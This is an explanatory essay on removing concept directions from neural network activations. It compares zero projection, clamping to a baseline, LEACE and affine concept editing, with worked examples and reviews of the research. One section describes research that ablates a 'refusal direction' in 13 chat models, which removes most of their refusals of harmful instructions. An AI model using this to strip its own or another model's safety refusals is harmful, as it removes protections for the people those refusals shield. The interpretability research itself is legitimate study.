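# Removing a Concept Direction from a Neural Network: Zero Projection, Baseline Clamping and Linear Erasure

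## What it means to remove a direction from a network

Concept removal is a family of techniques for taking one piece of information out of a neural network while it runs. A researcher picks a concept, such as the gender of the person in a biography or the part of speech of a word, finds how the network's internal numbers vary with it, and edits those numbers to remove that variation. Most of this work serves one of two purposes. Fairness researchers want to stop a classifier from using an attribute such as gender when it predicts, say, a profession. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, remove a concept and see what changes to learn how much the model relies on it.

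Papers tend to describe several common edits as removing a concept. Zero projection sets the activation's component along the concept direction to zero. Baseline clamping sets that component to one fixed value for every input, usually an average. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest edit after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. The edited model may not behave as if it had never represented the concept, because an edit can remove the information it targets and still leave an activation value that never occurs on ordinary inputs.

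### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model holds a list of numbers called the activation, which can be treated as a vector with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, edits that remove a direction usually act on the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever a layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer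 cancels it.

The residual stream is a convenient place for an edit because it is the only path from the early layers to the late ones. A change made at one layer, at every token position, therefore reaches all later layers. This also makes the edit risky, because training fitted the later layers to the activations that the earlier layers normally produce, and they are not retrained after the edit.

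Editing a concept requires some idea of where the network represents it. The usual assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that features of the input correspond to directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how one activation can lie far along directions for tallness, symmetry, "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn" at once. How well the assumption holds varies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that claims of linear representation are well defined only relative to a specific model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. A concept direction is therefore specific to one labelled dataset and one layer.

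The standard way to find it is to subtract two averages. For the concept of grammaticality, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) takes 1,600 sentences with labels, averages the representations of the grammatical and the ungrammatical ones separately, and subtracts; it repeats this 100 times with fresh random samples. The result is the difference in means:

δ = E[x | concept present] − E[x | concept absent]

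δ is a crude statistic, but any linear predictor that beats a constant guess at a two-valued concept must read at least partly along it. A blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, proves that, under the usual loss functions, such a predictor must have a positive inner product with δ.

Dividing δ by its length gives a unit vector r. The projection of an activation x on r is the number rᵀx, the sum of the products of matching entries. It measures how far x lies along r from the origin, the point where every entry is zero. There is no general reason why inputs without the concept should project to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object to the assumption that they do, because typical activations are often far from the origin and the typical level of most behaviours in a network is not "none".

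### One formula for the edits

Zero projection, clamping and LEACE (for a two-valued concept) all fit one formula:

x' = x − v(wᵀx − c)/(wᵀv)

Here x is the activation before the edit and x' the activation after it. The vector w measures the concept, so wᵀx is the current reading, and c is the reading the researcher wants instead. The edit moves the activation along the direction v. Adding one v changes the reading by wᵀv, so dividing the surplus wᵀx − c by wᵀv gives the number of multiples of v to subtract. Applying wᵀ to both sides confirms that wᵀx' = c for every input.

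Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, explain why a feature's representation vector, along which it enters the activation, can differ from its probe vector, which reads it back out. In their illustration, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, so a happy text also moves the activation some way along the cat direction. A probe can still read "cat" perfectly if it is perpendicular to the "happy" vector. The best probe for a concept therefore depends on what else is in the space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, reach a similar distinction from geometry. Software stores both a displacement and a linear readout as lists of d numbers, but the two transform differently under a change of coordinates, and converting one into the other requires an additional assumption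 about how to measure lengths and angles.

Zero projection, also called directional ablation, sets w = v = r and c = 0, which reduces the formula to x' = x − r(rᵀx). *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) gives it in this form, with r computed from activations at the last token of each prompt.

Baseline clamping keeps w = v = r and changes only c. The target can be the dataset mean, which is the average of rᵀx over all inputs in a reference set, or the concept-absent mean, which is the average over only the inputs that lack the concept. Marshall and colleagues use the concept-absent mean in affine concept editing (ACE), then add a chosen multiple of δ if they want the concept at a level other than absent.

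LEACE uses different vectors for v and w. For a binary concept, v = δ, w = Σ⁻¹δ and c = wᵀμ, where μ is the mean of the dataset and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the activation vary together and must be invertible for this form. The general formula in *LEACE* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, rescales the activations until they vary equally in every direction, projects out the part that covaries with the concept label, and then undoes the rescaling. It reduces to the form above because, as a second EleutherAI post explains, the covariance between the activation and a binary label is δ times the variance of the label. This leaves only one direction to project out, and the rescaling remains as the factor Σ⁻¹ in w.

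All of these edits erase the concept because they move activations along δ. After an edit of the general form, the difference between the two class means is δ − v(wᵀδ)/(wᵀv), which is zero exactly when v is parallel to δ. The *LEACE* paper proves that the class means are equal exactly when no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, a condition called linear guardedness. The target c does not affect whether this condition holds, and neither does w, as long as wᵀδ is not zero. Instead, w and c determine where the activations end up and how far they move.

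Zero projection and LEACE are the same edit when the activations have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance, that is, equal spread in all directions and no correlations. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that zero projection is the smallest guarding edit under these conditions. In the formula, Σ⁻¹δ becomes δ, and wᵀμ becomes 0. A defender of zero projection would therefore have to show that real activations meet these conditions, or centre and rescale them first so that they do.

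### A worked example

Suppose activations have two entries and half of the inputs have the concept. Inputs without it have mean activation (6, 2), and inputs with it have mean activation (10, 2). Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, so an activation with a high second entry tends to have a high first entry.

The difference in means is δ = (4, 0), the unit direction is r = (1, 0) and the dataset mean is μ = (8, 2). Over the whole dataset, the first entry has variance 5, of which 1 comes from within the classes and 4 from the gap between them. The covariance matrix Σ has rows (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (2, −1). The second entry has the same mean in both classes, so on its own it doesn't help a linear classifier. But it shares some of the first entry's variation that is unrelated to the concept, and giving it a negative weight removes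 some of that variation.

The input (11, 3) has the concept. For LEACE, its reading is 2·11 − 3 = 19 and the target is 2·8 − 2 = 14. The reading exceeds the target by 5, and adding δ raises the reading by 8, so the edit subtracts 5/8 of δ, which lowers the first entry from 11 to 8.5. The other edits only replace the first entry. The last column of the table gives the mean squared distance that each edit moves an activation, taken over the whole dataset.

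| Edit | w | v | c | (11, 3) becomes | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero projection | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 3) | 69 |
| Clamping to the dataset mean | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 8 | (8, 3) | 5 |
| Clamping to the concept-absent mean | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 6 | (6, 3) | 9 |
| LEACE | (2, −1) | (4, 0) | 14 | (8.5, 3) | 4.75 |

The first entry has a within-class standard deviation of 1, so zero lies six standard deviations below the concept-absent mean. If each class follows a bell curve, about one concept-absent input in a billion has a first entry below zero. Zero projection therefore gives every input in this example a value that the network would practically never produce, which is what "off-distribution" means. The dataset mean is closer, but it lies between the two classes, two standard deviations from each class mean, and about one concept-absent input in 44 has a first entry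 above it. Of these three values, only the concept-absent mean is typical of any kind of input. These distances follow from the numbers chosen for the example. In a real model, the distance between zero and the ordinary activations has to be measured.

LEACE moves every input onto the sloping line where the first entry equals 7 plus half the second, so an input with a higher second entry keeps a higher first entry. When the second entry is 3, the expected first entry is about 6.5 without the concept and 10.5 with it, and LEACE sets it to 8.5, exactly halfway. Clamping gives every input the same first entry regardless of the second, which destroys the correlation between them. LEACE's mean squared change is only slightly smaller here, 4.75 against 5 for clamping, because the correlation is modest. In a four-point example in the *LEACE* paper, where the second entry is the sum of the first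 entry and the concept label, the perpendicular edit has a mean squared change of 2 and the slanted edit has 1.

The reader and the target can be chosen independently, so the formula permits mixtures. For example, keeping LEACE's w and v but setting c to the reading at the concept-absent mean, 2·6 − 2 = 10, moves (11, 3) to (6.5, 3), where one would expect a concept-absent input with this second entry to be. This mixture guards the concept as well as LEACE does, but its average edit is larger because it shifts the dataset mean by two units, as clamping to the concept-absent mean does.

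### The same information, a different model input

Zero projection turns x into x − r(rᵀx), and clamping turns it into x − r(rᵀx) + cr. The two results differ by cr, which is the same vector for every input, (8, 0) or (6, 0) in the example. Adding a known constant to a set of data does not change the information it contains, so for a given direction the two edits remove exactly the same information.

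Researchers usually test for leftover information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. If a linear probe βᵀx + b is trained on the zero-projected activations, replacing b with b − cβᵀr gives identical outputs on the clamped activations. Yao and colleagues state more generally that a probe with a bias term can cancel any shift of the whole space by adjusting its bias. A nonlinear probe can likewise subtract cr from its input first. A retrained probe can therefore recover the same information after clamping as after zero projection, so probing experiments give no reason to prefer one over the other.

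The argument needs a bias term or centred data. The probe formula in the grammaticality paper has no bias term, so its decision boundary passes through the origin. On the uncentred example data, the probe would give the two class means scores of 24 and 40 and classify everything as "present".

The equivalence also holds for LEACE, though showing it takes a little more algebra. Each of the four edits in the table discards the position along δ and keeps the rest, so the output of any one edit determines the output of the others. In the example, the second entry is always unchanged, and the first becomes either a constant or a function of the second. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights may score slightly differently after LEACE, but only because LEACE stretches the remaining space and so changes the effect of the penalty.

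The later layers of the network also have bias terms, but training set these to suit the unedited activations, and they stay fixed after the edit. For example, a neuron in a later layer might compute max(0, 2 − x₁), where x₁ is the first entry. On ordinary inputs it outputs 0, since x₁ would have to fall more than four standard deviations below the concept-absent mean to activate it. It still outputs 0 after clamping to 6 or 8, but after zero projection it outputs 2 on every input. Retraining the neuron on the zero-projected activations could adjust its bias and remove this difference, as it does for the probe.

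Normalisation also makes the choice of constant matter. Transformer layers commonly rescale the activation before using it, and one common method, RMSNorm, divides all entries by their root mean square. This turns (8, 3), the result of clamping to the dataset mean, into about (1.32, 0.50), and (0, 3), the result of zero projection, into about (0, 1.41). Neither edit changed the second entry, but after normalisation it is almost three times as large with zero projection as with clamping. This two-dimensional example exaggerates the effect because the first entry makes up most of the length of (8, 3). In a real model, the size of the effect depends on how much of the activation's length lies along r.

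A later layer might use the reading 2x₁ − x₂, which averages 10 without the concept and 18 with it. After LEACE, this reading is 14 for every input, halfway between the two averages. If the layer applies a threshold at 14, its output may be arbitrary. If it responds in proportion to the reading, it responds to every input as if half of the concept were present.

Marshall and colleagues report a case in which the constant c seems to have determined the outcome. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, zero projection made the model produce nonsense, but the text stayed coherent when they set the component along the same direction to its concept-absent mean. Both edits remove the same information, so lost information cannot explain the difference. The case shows that the choice of c can matter a great deal to a frozen network, but not how often it does, since it involves only one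 model and they found zero projection much milder in Llama 2.

### Three readings of "never represented"

People use the phrase "as if it had never represented the concept" to mean at least three different things. They may mean that the model should behave as if the input had lacked the concept, as if its later layers could not read the concept, or as if it had never learned the concept.

Removing gender from a biography, from what a model's later layers can read, and from what the model has learned can have different effects. A model given a biography with no sign of the subject's gender can still keep its pronouns consistent once it has chosen one. If its later layers cannot read gender, the model may have to guess again at each pronoun. A model that never learned about gender might not expect pronouns to agree with anything.

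If the standard is the same model's run on an input that lacked the concept, the edited activation should lie where activations for such inputs normally lie. This favours the concept-absent mean as a target. Marshall and colleagues derive their method from the requirement that, with the concept set to absent, the edited activations have the same mean as the unedited activations of inputs without the behaviour. In the example, that mean is (6, 2). However, matching the mean does not reproduce the rest of the distribution. Concept-absent inputs have a spread of 1 along r, and clamping reduces it to zero. The edit also changes activations for inputs that never had the concept, moving (5, 2) to (6, 2) for no benefit.

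This standard also assumes that some inputs lack the concept, which isn't true of part of speech. The experiments in the *LEACE* paper use 18 coarse categories, and every word belongs to one of them. There is therefore no concept-absent class to average over, which leaves the dataset mean as the natural target. Grammaticality is an in-between case. Ungrammatical sentences lack it, but a model that treats every sentence as ungrammatical has not really lost the concept.

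If the standard is that later layers cannot read the concept, only the information left in the activations matters, not their position. When v is parallel to δ, all four edits in the table meet this standard for linear readers, but a network's later layers are not linear. The *LEACE* paper states that if no classifier in some family can beat a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, provided that the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers may not be, because a nonlinear layer can in principle take information that they cannot detect and write it back into the stream in a form that the next layer can easily read. Partly for this reason, the paper also proposes concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. It fits the erasers in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the activations in all later layers, and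 erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may miss part of the concept.

The demand that the model never learned the concept is of a different kind, because it compares two sets of weights. A model that had not learned the concept would have no δ to remove at this layer. It would presumably have used the space for something else, and its later layers would have no components that read the concept. Comparing activations entry by entry can't test whether the demand is met. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The coordinates of two separately trained models therefore have no common meaning, and a fair comparison has to use the models' behaviour.

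The same edit can also have opposite effects on a frozen network and on one trained on the edited data. The second EleutherAI post describes a variant called Oracle LEACE, which uses the true label of each input. With classes of equal size, it subtracts half of δ from inputs that have the concept and adds half of δ to those that do not, so (11, 3) would go to (9, 3). The class means then coincide, and no linear classifier can find the concept. Yet in preliminary experiments, networks that EleutherAI trained from scratch on data edited in this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Because the edit depends on the label, it leaves traces of the label that a network can learn to use during training. EleutherAI suspects that the variant is most useful on a frozen model, which cannot adapt to those traces. Ordinary LEACE does not use the label of the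 input it edits, so it cannot add information about the concept in this way. But it still edits a model that learned the concept, and comparing that model with one that did not requires training the second model.

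## The case for setting the projection to zero

A linear layer multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so a component of zero along r contributes nothing to the layer's output. Defenders of zero projection consider a concept absent inside a network when its component contributes nothing in this way. They first made this case for word vectors and simple classifiers, and later for chat models.

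### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method meant to achieve linear guardedness for attributes such as gender. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then projects the data onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. For a two-valued attribute, this is zero projection along the classifier's weight vector, and afterwards the classifier gives every input the same score. A second classifier, trained on the projected data, may still predict the attribute using another direction, so INLP repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

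Part of their argument for this edit is that an orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point in the nullspace, so it disturbs the distances between vectors less than any other projection onto that space. They add in a footnote that if the predictor is a linear regression, the projection gives every input "the non-informative value of zero". Zero is non-informative only if the predictions average zero, which normally requires centred data. In the worked example, the reading 2x₁ − x₂ averages 10 even without the concept, so a reading of zero would be strong evidence that the concept is absent.

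The same example shows why INLP needs several rounds. The best linear classifier has weights (2, −1), which are not parallel to δ. Projecting out that direction shrinks the gap between the class means from (4, 0) to (0.8, 1.6). That is still about one and a half within-class standard deviations, enough for a second classifier to detect, and removing the second direction too leaves nothing of a two-dimensional activation. Zero projection along δ removes the gap between the means in one round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that, on real word vectors, one projection along the difference in means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. Extra rounds also shorten the vectors, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that enough rounds would reduce them to zero.

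Ravfogel and colleagues ran those 35 rounds on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, using 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, although a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. The vectors also matched human judgements of word similarity better afterwards, with their correlation on SimLex-999, a standard test set, rising from 0.373 to 0.489.

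Setting the projection to zero suits gender in word vectors, because a neutral word naturally belongs between the male and female ones. However, the researchers chose neutral words whose component along the direction from "she" to "he" was below 0.03, so the training data could not be used to test whether ordinary neutral words also lie near zero.

For classifiers, their procedure freezes the network, projects the attribute out of its last hidden representation and then retrains the final layer. When they predicted professions from biographies using BERT, a language model from 2018, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the average gap between men and women in correct predictions fell from 0.184 to 0.095. Because the final layer is retrained, a good result is weak evidence that zero works better than another constant.

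### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which properties of a word BERT uses to predict words, as opposed to which ones a probe can detect. They removed a property from BERT's final activations with iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and passed the result to the original, frozen word-prediction layer. If accuracy fell, they concluded that the layer had been using the property. The edited model is meant to show how BERT would predict words without access to that property.

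Any large edit might lower accuracy, so the experiment also removed an equal number of random directions as a control. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, in percent, when the word is included in its input. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Before | After random removal | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (grammatical relations) | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
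| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entities | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that dependency labels, part of speech and named entities are important for word prediction, while phrase boundaries are not, at least at this point in the network. Probes could detect all six properties well, but how well they detected a property did not correlate significantly with its importance. The two part-of-speech results are the best evidence, because random removal did far less damage than INLP. The evidence for dependency labels is weak, because INLP removed 96% of the dimensions and removing that many at random was almost as destructive. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the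 word hidden from BERT, INLP and random removal gave the same accuracy for dependency labels, 4.67%.

When the word was hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy much more for some parts of speech than for others. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions and from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners, but only from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns. In sentences the researchers inspected, "and", "of" and "a" turned into "rotate", "say" and "final", as one would expect if the model had lost the information about which part of speech belongs in the gap.

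Another possible explanation depends on the choice of zero. Zero projection removes the average component along each direction as well as the variation around it. At the last layer, removing the average shifts each word's score by the same amount on every input. This shift contains no information about the sentence, but it could make common function words less likely everywhere. The random control also removes part of the average, with 264 random directions removing about a third of its squared length in expectation, but the directions that INLP finds may contain more of it.

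A second control has a similar gap. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct part-of-speech label and trained new output weights to use it, and accuracy rose to 97.26%. But the new weights could have compensated for a fixed shift in the activations as well as for the missing information. Restoring the removed component's average but not its variation would separate the two explanations. Researchers have since rerun amnesic probing with erasers that change the activations less.

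Elazar and colleagues urged care in interpreting their result causally, because INLP removes only linearly available information and the directions may reflect features that merely correlate with the property. They also found that later layers could restore the removed information. After they erased coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers came within 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points of their usual accuracy.

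### A single direction in 13 chat models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) applied zero projection to refusal, the tendency to decline certain requests, in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in mean activation between harmful and harmless instructions, chose one of these differences as the refusal direction, and set the activations' component along it to zero at every layer and token position.

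Editing every layer prevents later layers from writing the component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives the same reasoning for a different behaviour in an 80-layer model, where the aim was for "downstream layers" to "read zero signal" along the direction. Removing the fitted direction eliminated most of the behaviour, leaving 9 cases in one half of the data and 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left the behaviour in place, although it changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in the first half and 44 of 50 in the second.

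The edit had little effect on general capability, as measured by MMLU (broad knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Arditi and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 edited models, all but Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, scored within the 99% confidence interval of the original on these and two other benchmarks. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently. Many of its questions concern misinformation and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may be an effect of removing the concept itself.

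The authors attribute the mild side effects to the position of harmless inputs. The projection on the refusal direction is already about zero for most harmless prompts, but strongly positive for harmful ones. Setting it to zero therefore hardly changes harmless inputs and moves harmful inputs to about the same level. Subtracting a fixed multiple of δ from every activation would be worse, because it would push harmless inputs below their normal level. The authors also report that, on harmless prompts, adding the average harmful projection to the component worked about as well as replacing the component with it, as would be expected if the component was already close to zero.

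This is a strong defence of the edit, and unlike the "non-informative value" in INLP, it is a claim about where a network's activations normally lie. But the benchmark results support it less directly than they seem to, because the researchers chose their directions partly for mild side effects. They kept a candidate only if removing it changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by less than 0.1 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If harmless inputs had a large projection on a direction and later layers relied on that projection, the direction would probably have failed this test. The results therefore show that each of the 13 models had at least one usable direction that passed, but not that a difference in means usually passes.

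*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares removing a concept's direction with removing a random direction, for many concepts. In the cases where removing the concept direction reduced the separation between classes, the average reduction was 66.3%, while removing a random direction reduced it by roughly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. The comparison leaves out most concepts in two sizes of GPT-2, where removing the concept direction often increased the separation. It is good evidence that the choice of direction matters, but it does not compare setting the projection to zero with setting it to any other constant.

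### When zero is the concept-absent value

Write m for the concept-absent mean of the projection and s for the standard deviation of the projection among concept-absent inputs. The mean squared distance that each edit moves these inputs is:

zero projection: m² + s²

clamping to the concept-absent mean: s²

Setting the projection to zero instead of the concept-absent mean m adds m² to the disturbance, so the case for zero holds when m is near zero. In the worked example, m = 6 and s = 1, so the disturbance is 37 with zero projection and 1 with clamping to m. If both classes sat six units lower along r, with means (0, 2) and (4, 2), the two edits would be identical.

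Whether the concept-absent mean is close enough to zero depends on what it is compared with. Suppose activations have a length of about 100, and their projections on r average 3 without the concept and 30 with it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. The concept-absent mean is then a tenth of the concept-present mean and 3% of the activation's length, so it would look like zero on a plot. But zero is six standard deviations below that mean, as far outside the ordinary range as in the worked example. Setting the projection to zero would only slightly change the output of a later layer that responds in proportion to the component, but a neuron with a threshold between 0 and 3 might switch on for every input.

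A plot can show the distance between the two classes without showing how far either lies from the origin. The group's earlier blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, plots activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. The first of these cleanly separates harmful from harmless prompts in the middle and late layers. But the standard form of the analysis subtracts the dataset mean before plotting, so zero on the plot's axes is the average activation rather than an activation of zero.

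The condition also has to hold everywhere the edit applies. The researchers computed their directions from a few token positions at the end of the prompt, but edited all positions and layers. Harmless prompts could project to about zero at the end of the prompt in a middle layer but have a larger component along the direction elsewhere.

This condition is incompatible with the one that makes zero uninformative for INLP, where zero is the midpoint between two groups, such as male and female words. For refusal, zero is the level of the inputs without the concept. If the classes are of equal size and the projections average zero over the whole dataset, the concept-absent mean is minus half the length of δ, and zero is halfway between that mean and the concept-present mean. Anyone arguing for zero has to decide which meaning applies before measuring anything. Part of speech has no concept-absent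 class, so zero can only mean the midpoint.

### Changing the weights so that nothing writes along the direction

Zero projection also has a version that edits the weights permanently. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream through a matrix W, so a layer with internal output t adds Wt. Replacing W with

W' = W − r(rᵀW)

makes every column of the matrix perpendicular to r. Then rᵀW't = 0 for any t, and the layer can no longer change the component along r. If the token and position embeddings, the attention and feed-forward output matrices and any bias vectors they add all receive the same treatment, the component starts at zero and stays there through every layer. Arditi and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the same activations as zero projection after every write to the stream.

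Ravfogel and colleagues point out that INLP's projection P can be applied to the classifier's weights instead of the activation. A classifier with weights W gives the same output on the projected input Px as one with weights WP gives on the original input x. With the changed weights, the activation still contains the component, but the component no longer affects the classifier's output. Zero is the only constant for which editing the activation is equivalent to changing the weights this way, since any other value would add something to the output.

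The blog post describes the weight edit as a way to "prevent the model from ever representing this direction". This is literally true of the direction, because the edited network cannot produce a component along r on any input. That is probably the strictest sense in which a network can fail to represent a direction.

Setting the projection to zero stops the network from writing along r, but the network may still write the concept along other directions. Ravfogel and colleagues found that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions in word vectors carried information about gender. The blog post also leaves open whether its direction represents "harm", "danger" or something with no simple interpretation.

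Another difficulty is that the later layers, which read the stream, were trained on a component along r that varied from input to input. In a network that had never written along r, those layers would have adapted to a component of zero. The edited network has the same zero component as that hypothetical network, but its later layers are still those of the original. This matters little when m is near zero, because the later layers often received values near zero in training and learned to handle them. When m is large, they always receive zero, a value they rarely or never received in training.

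The weight edit also works for constants other than zero. Once no layer can write along r, adding cr to the embedding fixes the component at c in every layer, and adding further multiples of r to the layers' output biases would let c vary by layer. The layers would be just as unable to write the concept along r as they are with zero, so permanence is no reason to prefer zero to a baseline. Zero does have the advantage of not requiring an estimated constant.

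### Whether the origin has a special status

The usual objection is that zero has no special status. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it "an arbitrary value to the model" when the outputs of individual components are set to it, since there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral baseline for them. For directions, Marshall and colleagues add that nothing guarantees that the projected activation is meaningful.

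A defender of zero projection can reply that the architecture gives the origin a special role even if the data do not. The residual stream is a sum, so a component is zero when no layer writes to it, and a dataset average has no such interpretation. Layers read the stream through matrix multiplication, so a zero component contributes nothing to the result. RMSNorm divides by a length measured from the origin, so shifting every activation by a constant changes the network's computation in a way that adjusting biases cannot generally undo.

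This reply works only if layers write along r mainly when the concept is present, and often nothing enforces that. Bias vectors add the same amount on every input, and other features whose directions overlap r add to it whenever they occur. If these contributions average 6 on inputs without the concept, then despite the origin's special status in the architecture, a projection of zero is not a normal input, because the later layers never encountered a state in which no layer wrote anything along r.

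Some architectures meet the requirement. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied image classifiers whose hidden units pass through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. They found that fixing units at their mean activation damaged performance more than fixing them at zero, so they used zero in all their experiments. This is plausibly because many units output zero most of the time. If a unit outputs 0 on nine inputs in ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never outputs. Zero is both its most common value and its mean when the concept is absent. A transformer's residual stream has no such floor, so the component along an arbitrary direction can be positive or negative.

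Training can also push unrelated inputs towards zero on a concept's direction, so that setting the projection to zero changes them little. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) trains a network to reconstruct colours, reserving one internal dimension for red and penalising other colours for using it. Zeroing the weights that produce and read that dimension then removes red while preserving the colours perpendicular to it. Among the remaining colours, the reconstruction error rises steeply with similarity to red.

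In a model trained without such a penalty, the projection of concept-absent inputs has to be measured, and it can differ between layers and between models. Dang and Ngo (2026) find in *Centered Ablation* that harmless inputs can have a sizeable component along the refusal direction at the last layer, and the RWKV model's collapse under zero projection is hard to reconcile with a mean near zero. A researcher can check whether the mean is near zero by running concept-absent inputs through the unedited model and averaging their projections at every layer and token position that the edit will change. If the averages are far from zero, clamping would use them instead of zero.

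## The case for clamping to a baseline value

Marshall and colleagues argue for a measured baseline because they hold that networks encode concepts as affine functions of the activation. On this view, researchers have to use data to find the point in activation space that represents a concept's absence, and zero projection works only if that point happens to lie near the origin.

### Linear and affine functions

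The phrase "linear representation" covers two kinds of function. A strictly linear function has no constant term, so it equals zero at the origin. An affine function adds a constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is affine because it multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, and 0°F is well below freezing. With either kind, a step of a given size along the direction changes the output by the same amount wherever the step starts, so finding that a concept has a direction does not settle which kind encodes it.

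The difference appears when one assigns a level to the concept. On the linear view, the level a of an activation x is the number of multiples of δ it contains, counted from the origin:

a = δᵀx / ‖δ‖²

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. On the affine view, the count starts from a reference activation x₀ at which the concept has a known level:

a = δᵀ(x − x₀) / ‖δ‖²

In the worked example, δ is (4, 0) and the concept-absent mean (6, 2) can serve as x₀. The linear formula gives the average input a level of 1.5 without the concept and 2.5 with it, while the affine formula gives levels of 0 and 1.

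Under the affine formula, zero projection sets every input to the level −m/‖δ‖, where m is the concept-absent mean of the projection onto r. In the example this level is −1.5, so every input ends up beyond the concept-absent mean by 1.5 times the distance between the two classes. If m is about zero, as Arditi and colleagues report for refusal on harmless prompts, the level is also about zero and both views lead to the same edit.

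*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that m might not be zero because inputs without the behaviour may still contain some of whatever the direction encodes. Zero projection removes that as well. A refusal direction might also encode something about the tone of a reply, in which case ordinary prompts would have a moderate amount of it. Later layers would have been trained with that amount present, and clamping restores the average amount.

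### Deriving affine concept editing

The derivation of affine concept editing (ACE) starts from a property that Marshall and colleagues call standardisation. Setting the level should fix how strongly the model shows the behaviour, whatever the input. An edit that can do this has to discard the old component along r and write in a new one that depends only on the chosen level a:

x' = x − r(rᵀx) + (k + aℓ)r

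The unknowns are k, the component at level 0, and ℓ, the amount each further level adds. Multiplying by rᵀ gives rᵀx' = k + aℓ for every input, so two requirements are enough to determine both.

At level 0, the edited activations must have the same mean as the unedited activations of inputs without the concept. The mean projection of those inputs is m, so k = m.

At level 1, the edited activations must have the same mean as the activations for inputs with the concept. The class means differ by δ, and r points along δ, so the mean projection onto r for inputs with the concept is m + ‖δ‖. Therefore k + ℓ = m + ‖δ‖, and since k = m, ℓ = ‖δ‖.

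Since ‖δ‖r = δ, substituting both values gives

x' = x − r(rᵀx) + mr + aδ

With a = 0, this is clamping to the concept-absent mean. The second requirement also sets a unit, which clamping alone does not, because the vector that raises the level by one must be exactly δ.

The two requirements apply to the full mean activations, but the derivation solves only for the component along r. This is enough on the reference dataset because the class means differ only by δ and the edit does not change any perpendicular component. In the example, the second entry averages 2 in both classes before and after the edit. Solving only for the component along the removed direction would not be enough for a classifier direction such as INLP's (2, −1), because the class means would still differ after the edit, so no constant could bring both to (6, 2).

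The next table applies several edits to the two class means of the worked example.

| Edit | (6, 2), concept absent | (10, 2), concept present |
|---|---|---|
| Zero projection | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Zero projection, then adding δ | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Adding δ | (10, 2) | (14, 2) |
| ACE at level 0 | (6, 2) | (6, 2) |
| ACE at level 1 | (10, 2) | (10, 2) |

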